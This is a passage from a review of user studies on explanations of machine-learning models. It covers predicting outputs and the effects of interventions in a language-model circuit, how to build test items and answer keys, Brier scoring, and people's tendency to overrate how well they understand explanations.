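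| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, income records | Change, forward test | Change, counterfactual test | Rating, reviews | Rating, income records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
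| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's 11.3 points on income records and the prototype method's 9.5 points on the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so this is fairly weak evidence for either method. The results are also weak evidence against the other methods, because the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points in each direction and 39 tests were too few to rule out useful effects.

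The composite explanation had the second-highest rating for both types of data but no clear gain in accuracy on any test. On the counterfactual test, the 95% interval for its gain ran from roughly −2 to +17 points. Anyone who had only asked students for their opinion would have picked it as one of the best explanations. Ratings didn't predict success on individual questions either. For film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with anything from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise in accuracy, though Hase and Bansal say that a relationship may still exist.

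The composite combined four accounts of a prediction, each with different content, whereas a combined circuit explanation presents the same nine idea units twice, once as a graph and once as a narrative. This result therefore doesn't show whether that combination works.

Individual questions can help show why explanations fail. In one, the model had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. The edited version, which was ungrammatical, began with "A teary film" and ended with "vibrant with devoid events", and the model judged it negative. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive prediction very likely. The edit removed that word, so students couldn't use the rule to predict the new output. Only 7 of 13 students who had seen explanations of various kinds got this question right. Circuit explanations have the same weakness, because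 an edited prompt may activate features that the graph doesn't contain.

### Separate groups and useless explanations

Some of the improvement between rounds may come from practice, because by the last phase students have studied the same examples twice and answered the same questions once before. Hase and Bansal's claim that only the explanations can account for the improvement is therefore too strong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise the fixed order for this reason and use different people for each condition.

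They ran their experiments online with 1,150 participants and image classifiers. The explanations were heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced the classifier. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images followed by seven new images for which they predicted the classifier's output. They saw no explanations for the new images, but could look back at the training examples, so they had less to remember. Some participants received no heat maps. Others received heat maps computed from the picture alone, to control for the possibility that people try harder simply because they have something extra to look at.

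One of the classifiers was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images, so knowing about dogs did not help participants predict its outputs. By the third round, participants predicted 62.9% of the outputs correctly without heat maps, 61.4% with useless ones, and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, the best kind. However, none of the six kinds of heat map helped with a classifier that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps showed people where to look but not what the classifier detected there. For example, highlighting the ears does not help much if both species have ears in the same place.

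They also found that a standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would help. The relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. So a research group that finds a faithful circuit still has to test whether people can use it.

### Changing only the presentation

The closest precedent for comparing formats is an experiment that shows everyone the same system and varies only its presentation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 participants. They used a simple formula that predicted the prices of New York apartments. Each participant saw a version with either two features or eight, and the formula itself was either shown or hidden. The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded predictions, with one exception among the unusual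 apartments used to test for mistakes. Participants guessed what the formula would predict for each apartment, and their error was the difference between their guess and the formula's prediction.

People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors, as one would expect. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, larger than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments. The eight numbers and their weights are all anyone needs to work out the price, but seeing them seems to have made people's predictions worse. A graph with nine arrows may well contain more detail than helps some readers, and a prediction test could detect that.

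People who could predict the model well could still miss its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants in a note that such apartments were unusual, and the difference nearly vanished, which suggests that the formula's details had distracted people from the odd layout. Anyone who wants readers to find a model's faults would therefore need to test that directly, rather than infer it from how well they predict ordinary outputs.

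### Recent studies with language models

The human studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. These are not circuit explanations and may misrepresent the model's computation, but the studies show how the test works with modern models.

A language model's output is often a whole paragraph, and nobody can predict its exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the explanation into small units. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of an article about the Olympics should mention the opening ceremony. Human annotators checked whether each unit appeared in the output for an edited input. Between 81% and 89% of units did for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% for medical advice.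 Because the annotators compared texts and didn't predict anything, these figures measure whether the model follows its own explanations more than whether people understand them.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 participants a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an edited question, and asked them to predict the new answer, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions for each of seven kinds of edit, that is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be luck. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth's abstract describes the improvement in accuracy as consistent, but accuracy did not change for one kind of edit and fell slightly for another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase design.

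The kind of edit mattered far more than the explanation did:

| Edit | Example | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Adding context | Stating that the animal is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Reversing an assumption | Supposing that France had a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |

With yes/no answers, 36% is worse than random guessing. People were applying some rule to the reversed assumptions that usually gave the wrong prediction, and the explanations did little to correct it. When the edit was minor, participants often assumed that the model would repeat its answer. They were usually right, so the explanation could do little to improve their predictions.

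Participants also wrote a short reason for each prediction. They did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. Some did worse with the explanation because they relied on a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One participant noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* reports that explanations that are specific, confident and wrong can similarly mislead language models that stand in for readers.

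### Building items for the Dallas circuit

Suppose a test has 20 prompts like the Dallas one, each with a different American city, and the model gets 19 of them right. A reader who knows the state capitals will score 95% without reading the explanation. Even a perfect explanation could add only one more correct prediction, so the test has a ceiling effect. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models used as readers also predict the correct answer instead of using the explanation, and they recommend including extra items that the model gets wrong.

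In one experiment, Colin and colleagues dealt with prior knowledge another way, by using two plant families that most people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. A circuit for an obscure fact would work in the same way, but for the Dallas example the only option is to choose better edits. The prompts below are invented, and nobody can know how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to them without running it.

| Edited prompt | What geography suggests | What the nine units suggest | Worth using? |
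|---|---|---|---|
| "Fact: the capital of the state containing Houston is" | "Austin" | "Austin", if *Houston* activates *Texas* as *Dallas* does | No, since both lead to the same answer |
| "Fact: the largest city of the state containing Dallas is" | "Houston" | "Austin" loses the support of *say a capital* but keeps that of *Texas* and *Dallas* | Only if the model says "Austin" |
| "If Dallas were in California, the capital of the state containing Dallas would be" | "Sacramento" | *Dallas* still activates *Texas* and *say Austin*, which favours "Austin" | Only if the model says "Austin" |

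The last prompt reverses an assumption, like the edits that Hong and Roth's participants found hard. If the model answers "Houston" to the prompt about the largest city, none of the nine units could have produced that word, because the graph covers a prompt that didn't require it. Readers would then lose the mark for reasoning carefully from the explanation and gain it for ignoring the explanation, so the item has to be removed.

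For a good item, therefore, people who know the circuit well must be able to derive an answer from the nine units, that answer must differ from what geography suggests, and the model must produce it. Researchers could run a few hundred edits and keep those that pass. They should then add an equal number of ordinary prompts, or readers will soon work out that the obvious answer is always wrong. Offering the same four or five cities as options for every question would also help, since a reader who knows only that the model makes a mistake would still have to work out which city it outputs.

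Scores on such a test don't measure how well readers would predict the model's output on everyday prompts, because the researchers picked the items for being unusual. That matters little when comparing a graph with a narrative, since every group answers the same questions. The more serious risk is that hardly any edits will qualify as test items. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability close to 1 on the original prompt and may be just as reliable on most of the edited ones. Gemma-2-2B gives it a much lower probability and would probably make more errors, but the explanation would then have to describe Gemma's circuit instead.

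As with the transfer questions, some people should answer without any explanation. Another group could see only the names of the circuit's components, without arrows or sentences. This control is modeled on Colin and colleagues' useless heat maps. It also checks for leakage, since a name like *say Austin* hints at the answer by itself. If this group does as well as people who see the graph, the questions don't require the circuit.

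### Predicting from a surface rule

The main objection to all these tests is that people can predict outputs without knowing the mechanism. For example, the rule "the model names the capital of whatever state the city is in" predicts outputs very well for the Dallas prompt and similar prompts. Somebody could infer this rule from three examples, and it includes nothing about features, a *Texas* group or a shortcut.

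Well-chosen edits, the usual answer to this problem, can expose a reader who relies on a surface rule that the researchers have thought of, but they cannot show that a reader who passes has no other rule that works just as well. In the husky experiment, going by the animal in the picture would have been right on only half the images, and the people with the best heat maps did far better than that. But they had presumably learned something like "snow means wolf", which is a better surface rule that they could apply without knowing anything about what happens inside the classifier.

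Asking readers for a reason, as Hong and Roth did, takes little extra effort and catches some who predict the right output for the wrong reason. A reader who answers "'Austin', because *Dallas* still activates *Texas*" gets the same mark for the prediction as one who answers "'Austin', because Texans would never accept Sacramento", but shows a very different level of understanding. But written reasons favor readers of prose explanations, as written recall does, so it is safer to use them to check the questions during a trial than to add them to the score.

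Some edits, such as rewording the prompt, can help show how the model works but don't test whether a reader understands the explanation. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had only memorised the Dallas sentence, rewording it might well break the model's answer, whereas a model that uses *Texas* as an intermediate step should still output "Austin". But a reader who has never heard of the circuit will also predict "Austin".

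Editing the prompt can rarely show whether readers remember the shortcut in unit 9. The word "Dallas" feeds both the *Texas* group and the *say Austin* group, so replacing it changes both routes, and leaving it in place keeps both. Readers will therefore nearly always predict the same output whether or not they remember the shortcut. To tell who remembers it, researchers have to switch off the *Texas* group inside the model, leave the prompt unchanged, and ask readers what still supports "Austin".

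## Predicting what happens when part of the mechanism is changed

To predict what happens when someone switches off the *Texas* group, readers need to know which parts of the model the group feeds and what else feeds those parts. The rule that the model names the capital of a city's state doesn't help them, because it describes an intact model.

Interventions can also distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same predictions about every ordinary output. Someone who thinks Claude 3.5 Haiku memorised the Dallas sentence predicts "Austin", and so does someone who has read the nine idea units. But if the *Texas* group is switched off, the first expects no change, while the second expects "Austin" to become less likely. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) built a test on this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, and they argue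 that predicting the effect of an intervention is central to causal understanding.

Readers can still guess some answers from the names alone. Anyone who sees the label *say a capital* can guess that suppressing the group makes capitals less likely, so these questions also need the names-only control group.

### Switching off, strengthening and replacing

Take again the source feature that is active at 4 and contributes 2 to its target, alongside another input of −0.5. Researchers can change the source in several ways:

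| Change to the source | Source activation | Target's total input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.5 |
| Switched off | 0 | −0.5 |
| Doubled | 8 | 3.5 |
| Set to −2 times its original value | −8 | −4.5 |

Switching a feature off removes its contribution, whereas giving it a negative value reverses that contribution. Lindsey and colleagues used −2 times the original value to suppress groups in the Dallas circuit. A reader who is told that the group "stops working" will imagine a milder change than the one they made.

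The effect of a boost also depends on its strength. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying features while a model is writing has little effect at low strengths and produces incoherent text at high ones. The question "What happens if *Texas* becomes stronger?" therefore has no single answer unless it specifies how much stronger.

Researchers replace a component by suppressing it and activating another. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth in a model that handles both images and text. The later features and the output then switched from Mars to Earth. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines a related method, activation patching, as running the model on one prompt while giving chosen components the activations they had on another.

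Even specialists misunderstand these operations. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a slider for each component, where −1 removed the component's activation and +1 doubled it. Only one of the eight understood this, and four thought they were adjusting the model's weights. A test should therefore explain the operation with a small numerical example before the first question. Otherwise, it will partly measure who guessed the meaning of "suppress".

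### An early test with covered pictures

Zimmermann and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers often explain a unit in such a network with feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made by changing the pixels of a starting image, typically noise, until the unit responds strongly. Supporters of the method believe these images isolate what causes the response. Photographs might mislead, since dog eyes usually appear with dog faces and a viewer can't tell which the unit responds to.

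In each trial, participants saw up to nine reference images for a unit and a new photograph that activated it strongly. They also saw two copies of that photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch was placed where it reduced the unit's activation the most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The instructions avoided technical terms and described this copy as the one the machine "favored".

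Each participant saw only one of five kinds of reference:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine photographs that strongly activate the unit
- a mixture of five photographs and four visualizations
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references at all

The study involved 323 crowdworkers. The main comparison used 50 people per condition who had passed attention and effort checks, and each answered 18 scored questions. Accuracy was 67% with feature visualizations (the abstract gives 68%), between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with none. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

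Seven points is a small benefit, and simple rules account for much of the accuracy. Without seeing any references, a reader can get 63% right by always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, or by always choosing the one whose patch hides the plainer area. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers. They had designed the task and knew the method well, so many of the questions probably couldn't be answered from the references. Accuracy varied a lot between units. It was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and clearly below chance for another.

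The experiment also can't rule out modest differences between the kinds of reference. Zimmermann and colleagues report margins of two standard errors, or 3 to 5 points, for each group. The margin on the difference between two groups is therefore about 5 points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a 4-point advantage for one kind of image.

The same group had previously asked people which of two different images activates a unit more, a task closer to predicting an output. Photographs helped more than feature visualizations on that task, and the group replicated this online with some of the same units. Photographs showed no such advantage on the occlusion task, though that task may have been too noisy to reveal one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the format that best helps people predict outputs will also best help them predict the effects of interventions.

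These participants predicted something inside the network after a change to the picture, not to the network. Covering a dog's head is more like replacing Dallas with Oakland in a prompt than switching off a component, and the participants did not have to work out how one component affects another.

### Changing components inside the model

In the study by Labarta and colleagues, participants changed components inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The model had two known faults. Words written over a picture could override what the picture showed, and changing a man to a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. Participants first looked at a ranked list of the components behind a wrong answer, then used sliders to adjust them.

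All eight participants corrected both faults. Seven suppressed components they suspected, and two amplified components they wanted. Labarta and colleagues point out that ranking the components by their contribution to the wrong answer may have encouraged suppression. Six participants stated a hypothesis about the cause before intervening. But one person fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising it or finding the component responsible, so a successful repair doesn't show that the person understood the mechanism. Labarta and colleagues also acknowledge that the perfect success rate is a ceiling effect.

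Nobody scored the participants' predictions, although the set-up would have made this easy. If participants had to write down what they expected before moving each slider, the same session would test whether they could predict the effects of an intervention. Their answers would distinguish those who knew what a slider would do from those who found out by trial and error.

One scored test uses a language model in place of the reader. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains a preliminary experiment on features that look alike but can have different effects, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The language model received ten groups of three to five similar features and ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer the output. The score is the correct feature's position in that ranking, where 0 is perfect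 and 0.5 is chance.

| What the language model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates each feature | 0.457 |
| The text and the words each feature promotes | 0.446 |
| The text and each feature's downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based on descriptions alone were barely better than chance, and adding the connections improved them somewhat. With only ten groups, a couple of lucky guesses could account for part of the improvement. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Still, the design suggests asking readers to choose between components with similar names but different connections, so that they can't answer from the labels alone. For example, *capital* and *say a capital* have similar names, but only one of them has an arrow to *say Austin*.

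### What happened to the Dallas circuit

Before any intervention, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The table compares what the nine idea units imply about five interventions with the outcomes Lindsey and colleagues published. "Suppress" means setting a group to −2 times its usual activation.

| Intervention | What the nine units imply | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress *state* | *Texas* loses a minor source of support, so "Austin" becomes slightly less likely | "Austin" 91% |
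| Suppress *Dallas* | *Texas* and *say Austin* lose support, and another capital is a natural answer | "Albany" 34%, "Sacramento" 33% |
| Suppress *Texas* | "Austin" loses support, and another capital is a natural answer | "Austin" 6%, and no word above 11% |
| Suppress *say a capital* | "Austin" loses support but keeps that of *Texas* and *Dallas* | "Texas" 76%, "Austin" 1% |
| Replace *Texas* with *California* | The new group should favour its own capital, though the shortcut still favours "Austin" | "Sacramento" 97% |

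The *state* and *Dallas* results are close to what a careful reader would predict. For *Texas*, the reader's prediction would be half right, because "Austin" did become much less likely, but the model's top words included "located" and "not" instead of another capital. For *say a capital*, a reader could correctly predict that "Austin" becomes less likely, but couldn't derive the new answer, because none of the nine units connects the *Texas* group to the word "Texas". That connection presumably exists, but it wasn't needed in a graph of why the model says "Austin".

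Replacing *Texas* with California makes a weak test question because anyone who knows that Sacramento is the capital of California can answer it, though the result is good evidence that the model really uses an intermediate step. A reader who remembers the shortcut from *Dallas* to *say Austin* might even hesitate and do worse than one who has forgotten it. Lindsey and colleagues made similar replacements with Georgia ("Atlanta", 78%), British Columbia ("Victoria", 92%), China ("Beijing", 66%) and the Byzantine Empire ("Constantinople", 93%). Nobody could predict from the explanation that the three that were not US states would need the new features at 8 times their original strength, compared with 2 times for California and Georgia.

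This prompt has only ten published interventions, including the suppression of *capital*, which the table leaves out. That is too few for a whole test, and outsiders can't make new ones on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its internals aren't public. For open models, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a public tool that builds attribution graphs and lets users steer single nodes or whole supernodes. Researchers could use it to find the true outcome for each new question. AI agents might help propose interventions, but a person should check the answer key. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents generally produced well-grounded hypotheses but failed at testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run.

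### Scoring by direction, output and probability

The simplest method is to ask readers whether each group's activation, and the probability of "Austin", goes up, goes down or stays about the same. "About the same" needs a definition, such as within 15% of the original activation. The correct answer to most questions about suppression is "down", so the test should include groups that hardly change. For example, suppressing *Dallas* has little effect on *say a capital*. A reader who thinks everything in a circuit depends on everything else will get this question wrong.

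Another option is to have readers choose the model's most likely next word from a list. This works only if one word is clearly more likely than the others. When *Dallas* is suppressed, "Albany" is only one percentage point more likely than "Sacramento", so it makes little sense to mark one right and the other wrong. The options could instead be "a different state capital", "a city in Texas that isn't the capital", "the name of a state" and "still 'Austin'". Even then, no option is clearly the most likely when *Texas* is suppressed, so that question is better suited to scoring by direction.

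Readers can also state a probability. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how far such forecasts are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose three readers estimate the probability that "Austin" is still the model's most likely next word after each of three interventions:

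| Intervention | Is "Austin" still first? | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress *state* | Yes | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Suppress *say a capital* | No | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Suppress *Texas* | No | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.057** | **0.333** | **0.250** |

Reader A's score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3. Reader B was right about two of the three interventions but completely certain about the one they got wrong, so they did worse than Reader C, who said 50% every time. Exaggerating confidence also makes a reader's score worse on average. A reader who thinks an outcome has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, since 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

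Asking readers to give their confidence in each prediction as a percentage is useful because an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as Hong and Roth found with GPT-4's explanations. Counting correct answers would not reveal this overconfidence. But people differ in how comfortable they are with percentages, and a cautious reader who understands the circuit may score worse than a bold one. A few practice questions with feedback, on an unrelated topic, would reduce that problem.

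The Brier score also needs an event with a definite outcome. The nine units have no weights, so they don't determine whether "Austin" stays the model's top output after an intervention. Finding out requires running the model, so probabilities about the output mostly have to be scored against the model's behavior.

### When the model does not do what the explanation implies

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways an intervention's result can differ from the graph's prediction. A direct effect in the graph may be real but too weak to overcome other mechanisms missing from the graph. An indirect effect, which passes through several features, may not exist in the original model. Models can also compensate for an intervention. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that some models correct themselves while researchers are still steering them at intermediate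 strengths.

The *Texas* result may simply reflect how strongly the group was suppressed. Suppressing *Dallas* reduced the *Texas* group to 0% of its usual activation, and the model named other capitals. Suppressing *Texas* directly took the group to −200%, and the model named no capital with any confidence. Pushing the group that far below zero may have disrupted more than the choice of state. If so, a reader who predicted another capital was right about what the group does and wrong only about the effect of an unusually strong intervention.

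That reader's answer, "another capital", is correct if the answer key is based on the explanation but wrong if the key is based on the model. Scoring against the explanation tests only the reader, while scoring against the model tests the reader and the explanation together.

The two keys can differ a great deal. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2, a small older language model, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". According to the published explanation, some components suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. In the unmodified model, interventions on the copying components produced the answer that the explanation predicted 99.5% of the time, but interventions on the suppressing components did so only 64.5% of the time. The second figure rose to 93.0% after the model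 was trained further to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections. A reader who applied the explanation perfectly would therefore score almost 30 points higher on questions about the suppressing components, only because the model had changed.

Scoring against the model also makes it harder to tell formats apart. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that readers follow the explanation correctly on a share r of them, and that the explanation is right about the model on a share e. If the two kinds of error are independent, the readers' expected accuracy against the model is

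r × e + (1 − r) × (1 − e)

The last part covers questions where the reader misapplies a wrong explanation and gets the right answer by accident. Suppose one format gives r = 0.9 and another gives r = 0.6, a 30-point difference in comprehension. With e = 0.645, accuracy against the model would be about 62% and 53%, a difference of only 9 points. With e = 0.995, the difference would be almost 30 points.

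The explanation key is better for comparing formats because all readers receive the same circuit, and its mistakes shouldn't count against them. People who know the circuit should write the key before they see the model's results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to interpret the nine units in a way that fits those results.

Readers' predictions should be scored against the model's actual behavior (the model key) when the study asks whether people can use an explanation to repair or control a model, because reading the graph correctly doesn't help an engineer who then predicts the wrong outcome. The key should include the intact model's mistakes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) follows the same rule when it tests circuits without human readers, using the model's own answers as the target even where they are wrong.

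Researchers who have the resources should mark every answer against both keys. If many readers' answers match the explanation but not the model, the explanation needs work. If their answers match the model but not the explanation, they probably used outside knowledge. An example is a reader who predicts that the model will answer "Texas" without the *say a capital* group, since the nine units don't contain that answer. Using only questions on which the keys agree avoids the conflict but makes the explanation look more reliable than it is.

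The model key also has limits. In Lindsey and colleagues' method, an intervention's direct effects on some earlier features match the graph by construction, so part of the apparent agreement about internal groups is automatic. They regard effects on the output as the most important evidence. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) notes that two interventions can agree with each other even when the explanation is wrong, so repeating the intervention by another method isn't a complete safeguard.

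### Answering by following the arrows

Suppose readers are looking at the Dallas graph when asked, "If the *Texas* group is turned off, which parts of the circuit lose support?" They can answer by following the arrows from *Texas* to *say Austin* and the output. Anything those arrows don't reach stays the same. Readers could do this just as well if the boxes were labelled A to G and they had no idea what the diagram was about.

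Readers of the narrative can look up the answer too, but it takes them longer because they have to find each mention of *Texas* and work out that "this group" in one sentence refers to the features that promote capitals. An open-book test of such questions would probably favour the graph. Faster lookup is an advantage if engineers will always have the graph open while they work, but it is a problem for a test meant to measure what people understand. A closed-book test would avoid that problem but make scores depend more on memory.

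To find out how much of a question is tracing, researchers could give a separate group the graph with letters in place of names. If they answer as well as people with the labelled graph, the question tests whether people can follow arrows. Some kinds of question should be harder to answer this way:

- **Working backwards.** "Someone suppressed one group. As a result, *Texas* and *say Austin* lost nearly all their activity, while *state* and *say a capital* hardly changed. Which group was it?" The answer is *Dallas*. Readers still use the arrows, but they have to compare several candidates and rule out the others.
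- **Designing an experiment.** "How could you find out whether the shortcut alone can keep *say Austin* active?" Readers need to see that *say Austin* has three inputs, and then switch off *Texas* and *say a capital* while leaving *Dallas* alone.
- **Adding something that the graph lacks.** "Someone replaces *Texas* with *California*. What else must the model contain for 'Sacramento' to win?" It needs a link from *California* to "Sacramento", either directly or through a *say Sacramento* group. There is no such arrow to follow, although Lindsey and colleagues did find a *say Sacramento* group when they traced the Oakland prompt.
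- **Recognising what the graph leaves open.** "Someone switches off *Texas* and doubles *Dallas*. Does *say Austin* become more or less active?" The two changes work against each other, and without weights nobody can tell which is larger. "It depends on the strengths" should get full marks.

If "it depends" is correct only once in the test, readers may avoid it because it looks like a way of not answering, but if it is correct too often, they can choose it whenever they are unsure. Including it as an option for every question, and making it correct for perhaps one in five, would discourage both habits.

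## Ratings of understanding, effort and reading time

The tests described so far all require someone to write questions and an answer key. It is much easier to ask readers whether they understood and how hard they had to work, and to time their reading. Hase and Bansal found that such ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Psychologists already had reason to expect this, because people are especially likely to misjudge how well they understand mechanisms.

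### Rating before and after explaining

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, and then had them explain how the devices work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. Sample explanations of a crossbow showed them what low, middling and high understanding look like.
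2. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rated once more.

People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was clear for devices and natural phenomena, much smaller for facts and the plots of films, and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. If people were simply overconfident about everything, all of these ratings should have fallen.

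Part of the drop comes from the wording of the first question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the procedure with 83 students, using a zipper and a manual air pump. They asked some students to rate their general understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil had, and others to rate their understanding of the physical workings. The drop was 0.60 standard deviations smaller in the second group. Many people had apparently been rating how well they knew what a zipper does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that this confusion is easy to make in English, since someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it.

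A reader of the Dallas explanation could make the same mistake. If asked "Do you understand how the model arrives at 'Austin'?", they may say yes because they are thinking of going from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. It is better to ask "How well could you say which groups activate which?", because that question is about the circuit.

Wilson mentions regression to the mean as another possible explanation for the drop. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be closer to the average the next time. But this pulls low ratings up as well as high ones down, so it can't lower the average of a whole group unless the researchers selected people or items for their high first ratings. The drop also spreads to things people haven't explained, which is a bigger problem for interpreting an individual rating. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining an unrelated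 phenomenon also exposes the illusion, and Wilson found lower ratings for devices that her participants had not explained. So if readers rate their understanding of a circuit lower after a written recall test, they may have noticed a gap in what they know about the circuit, or the test may just have made them more modest.

### The illusion with AI explanations

Readers of a circuit explanation have only just read it, unlike people who rate their understanding of a zipper from what they have picked up over the years. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether the illusion also appears in people who have just studied an explanation of an AI system. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed which facts about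 the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction, and by how much.

Forty people took part over a video call with a supervisor, and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 several times during the study. Chromik and colleagues defined levels 1, 4 and 7. At level 1, people think they can name the facts the model uses. At level 4, they think they know which facts matter more. At level 7, they think they also know how much each value matters and how the facts interact.

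| When they gave the rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, the online participants rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanation. However, the last drop in each column is partly a reaction to a bad mark. The supervised participants answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online participants 2.66, where guessing would give 1.86. The drop after writing is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil found. That drop was clear in the supervised group, but in the online group it was small enough to be due to chance.

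Neither group's ratings fell after the test questions. People who had just given mostly wrong answers stayed about as confident in their understanding until they saw the results. Asking readers how they think they did is therefore no substitute for marking the test.

The evidence for the illusion is that the same people gave lower ratings later. We can't use these ratings to measure how far each person overestimated their own understanding, because a rating of 4.6 out of 7 and a score of 2.85 out of 8 are on different scales. A harder test would also have lowered the score without changing anyone's understanding.

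Chromik and colleagues list several causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion, and two apply directly to circuits. First, people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how it works. This is an easy mistake to make with the Dallas circuit, whose parts have names like *Texas* and *say Austin*. Second, people overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. A reader who gives a rating while the graph is still on the screen may be judging the graph instead of their memory of it.

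### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Inflated ratings can distort a comparison of explanation formats if some formats' ratings are inflated more than others', because the best format may then not come first. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that this can happen. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right in about three-quarters of cases. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and each participant saw both kinds of explanation.

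In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the job the AI is supposed to help with. In the second experiment, 65 people did that job, judging the meals themselves with the AI's recommendation and explanation in front of them.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
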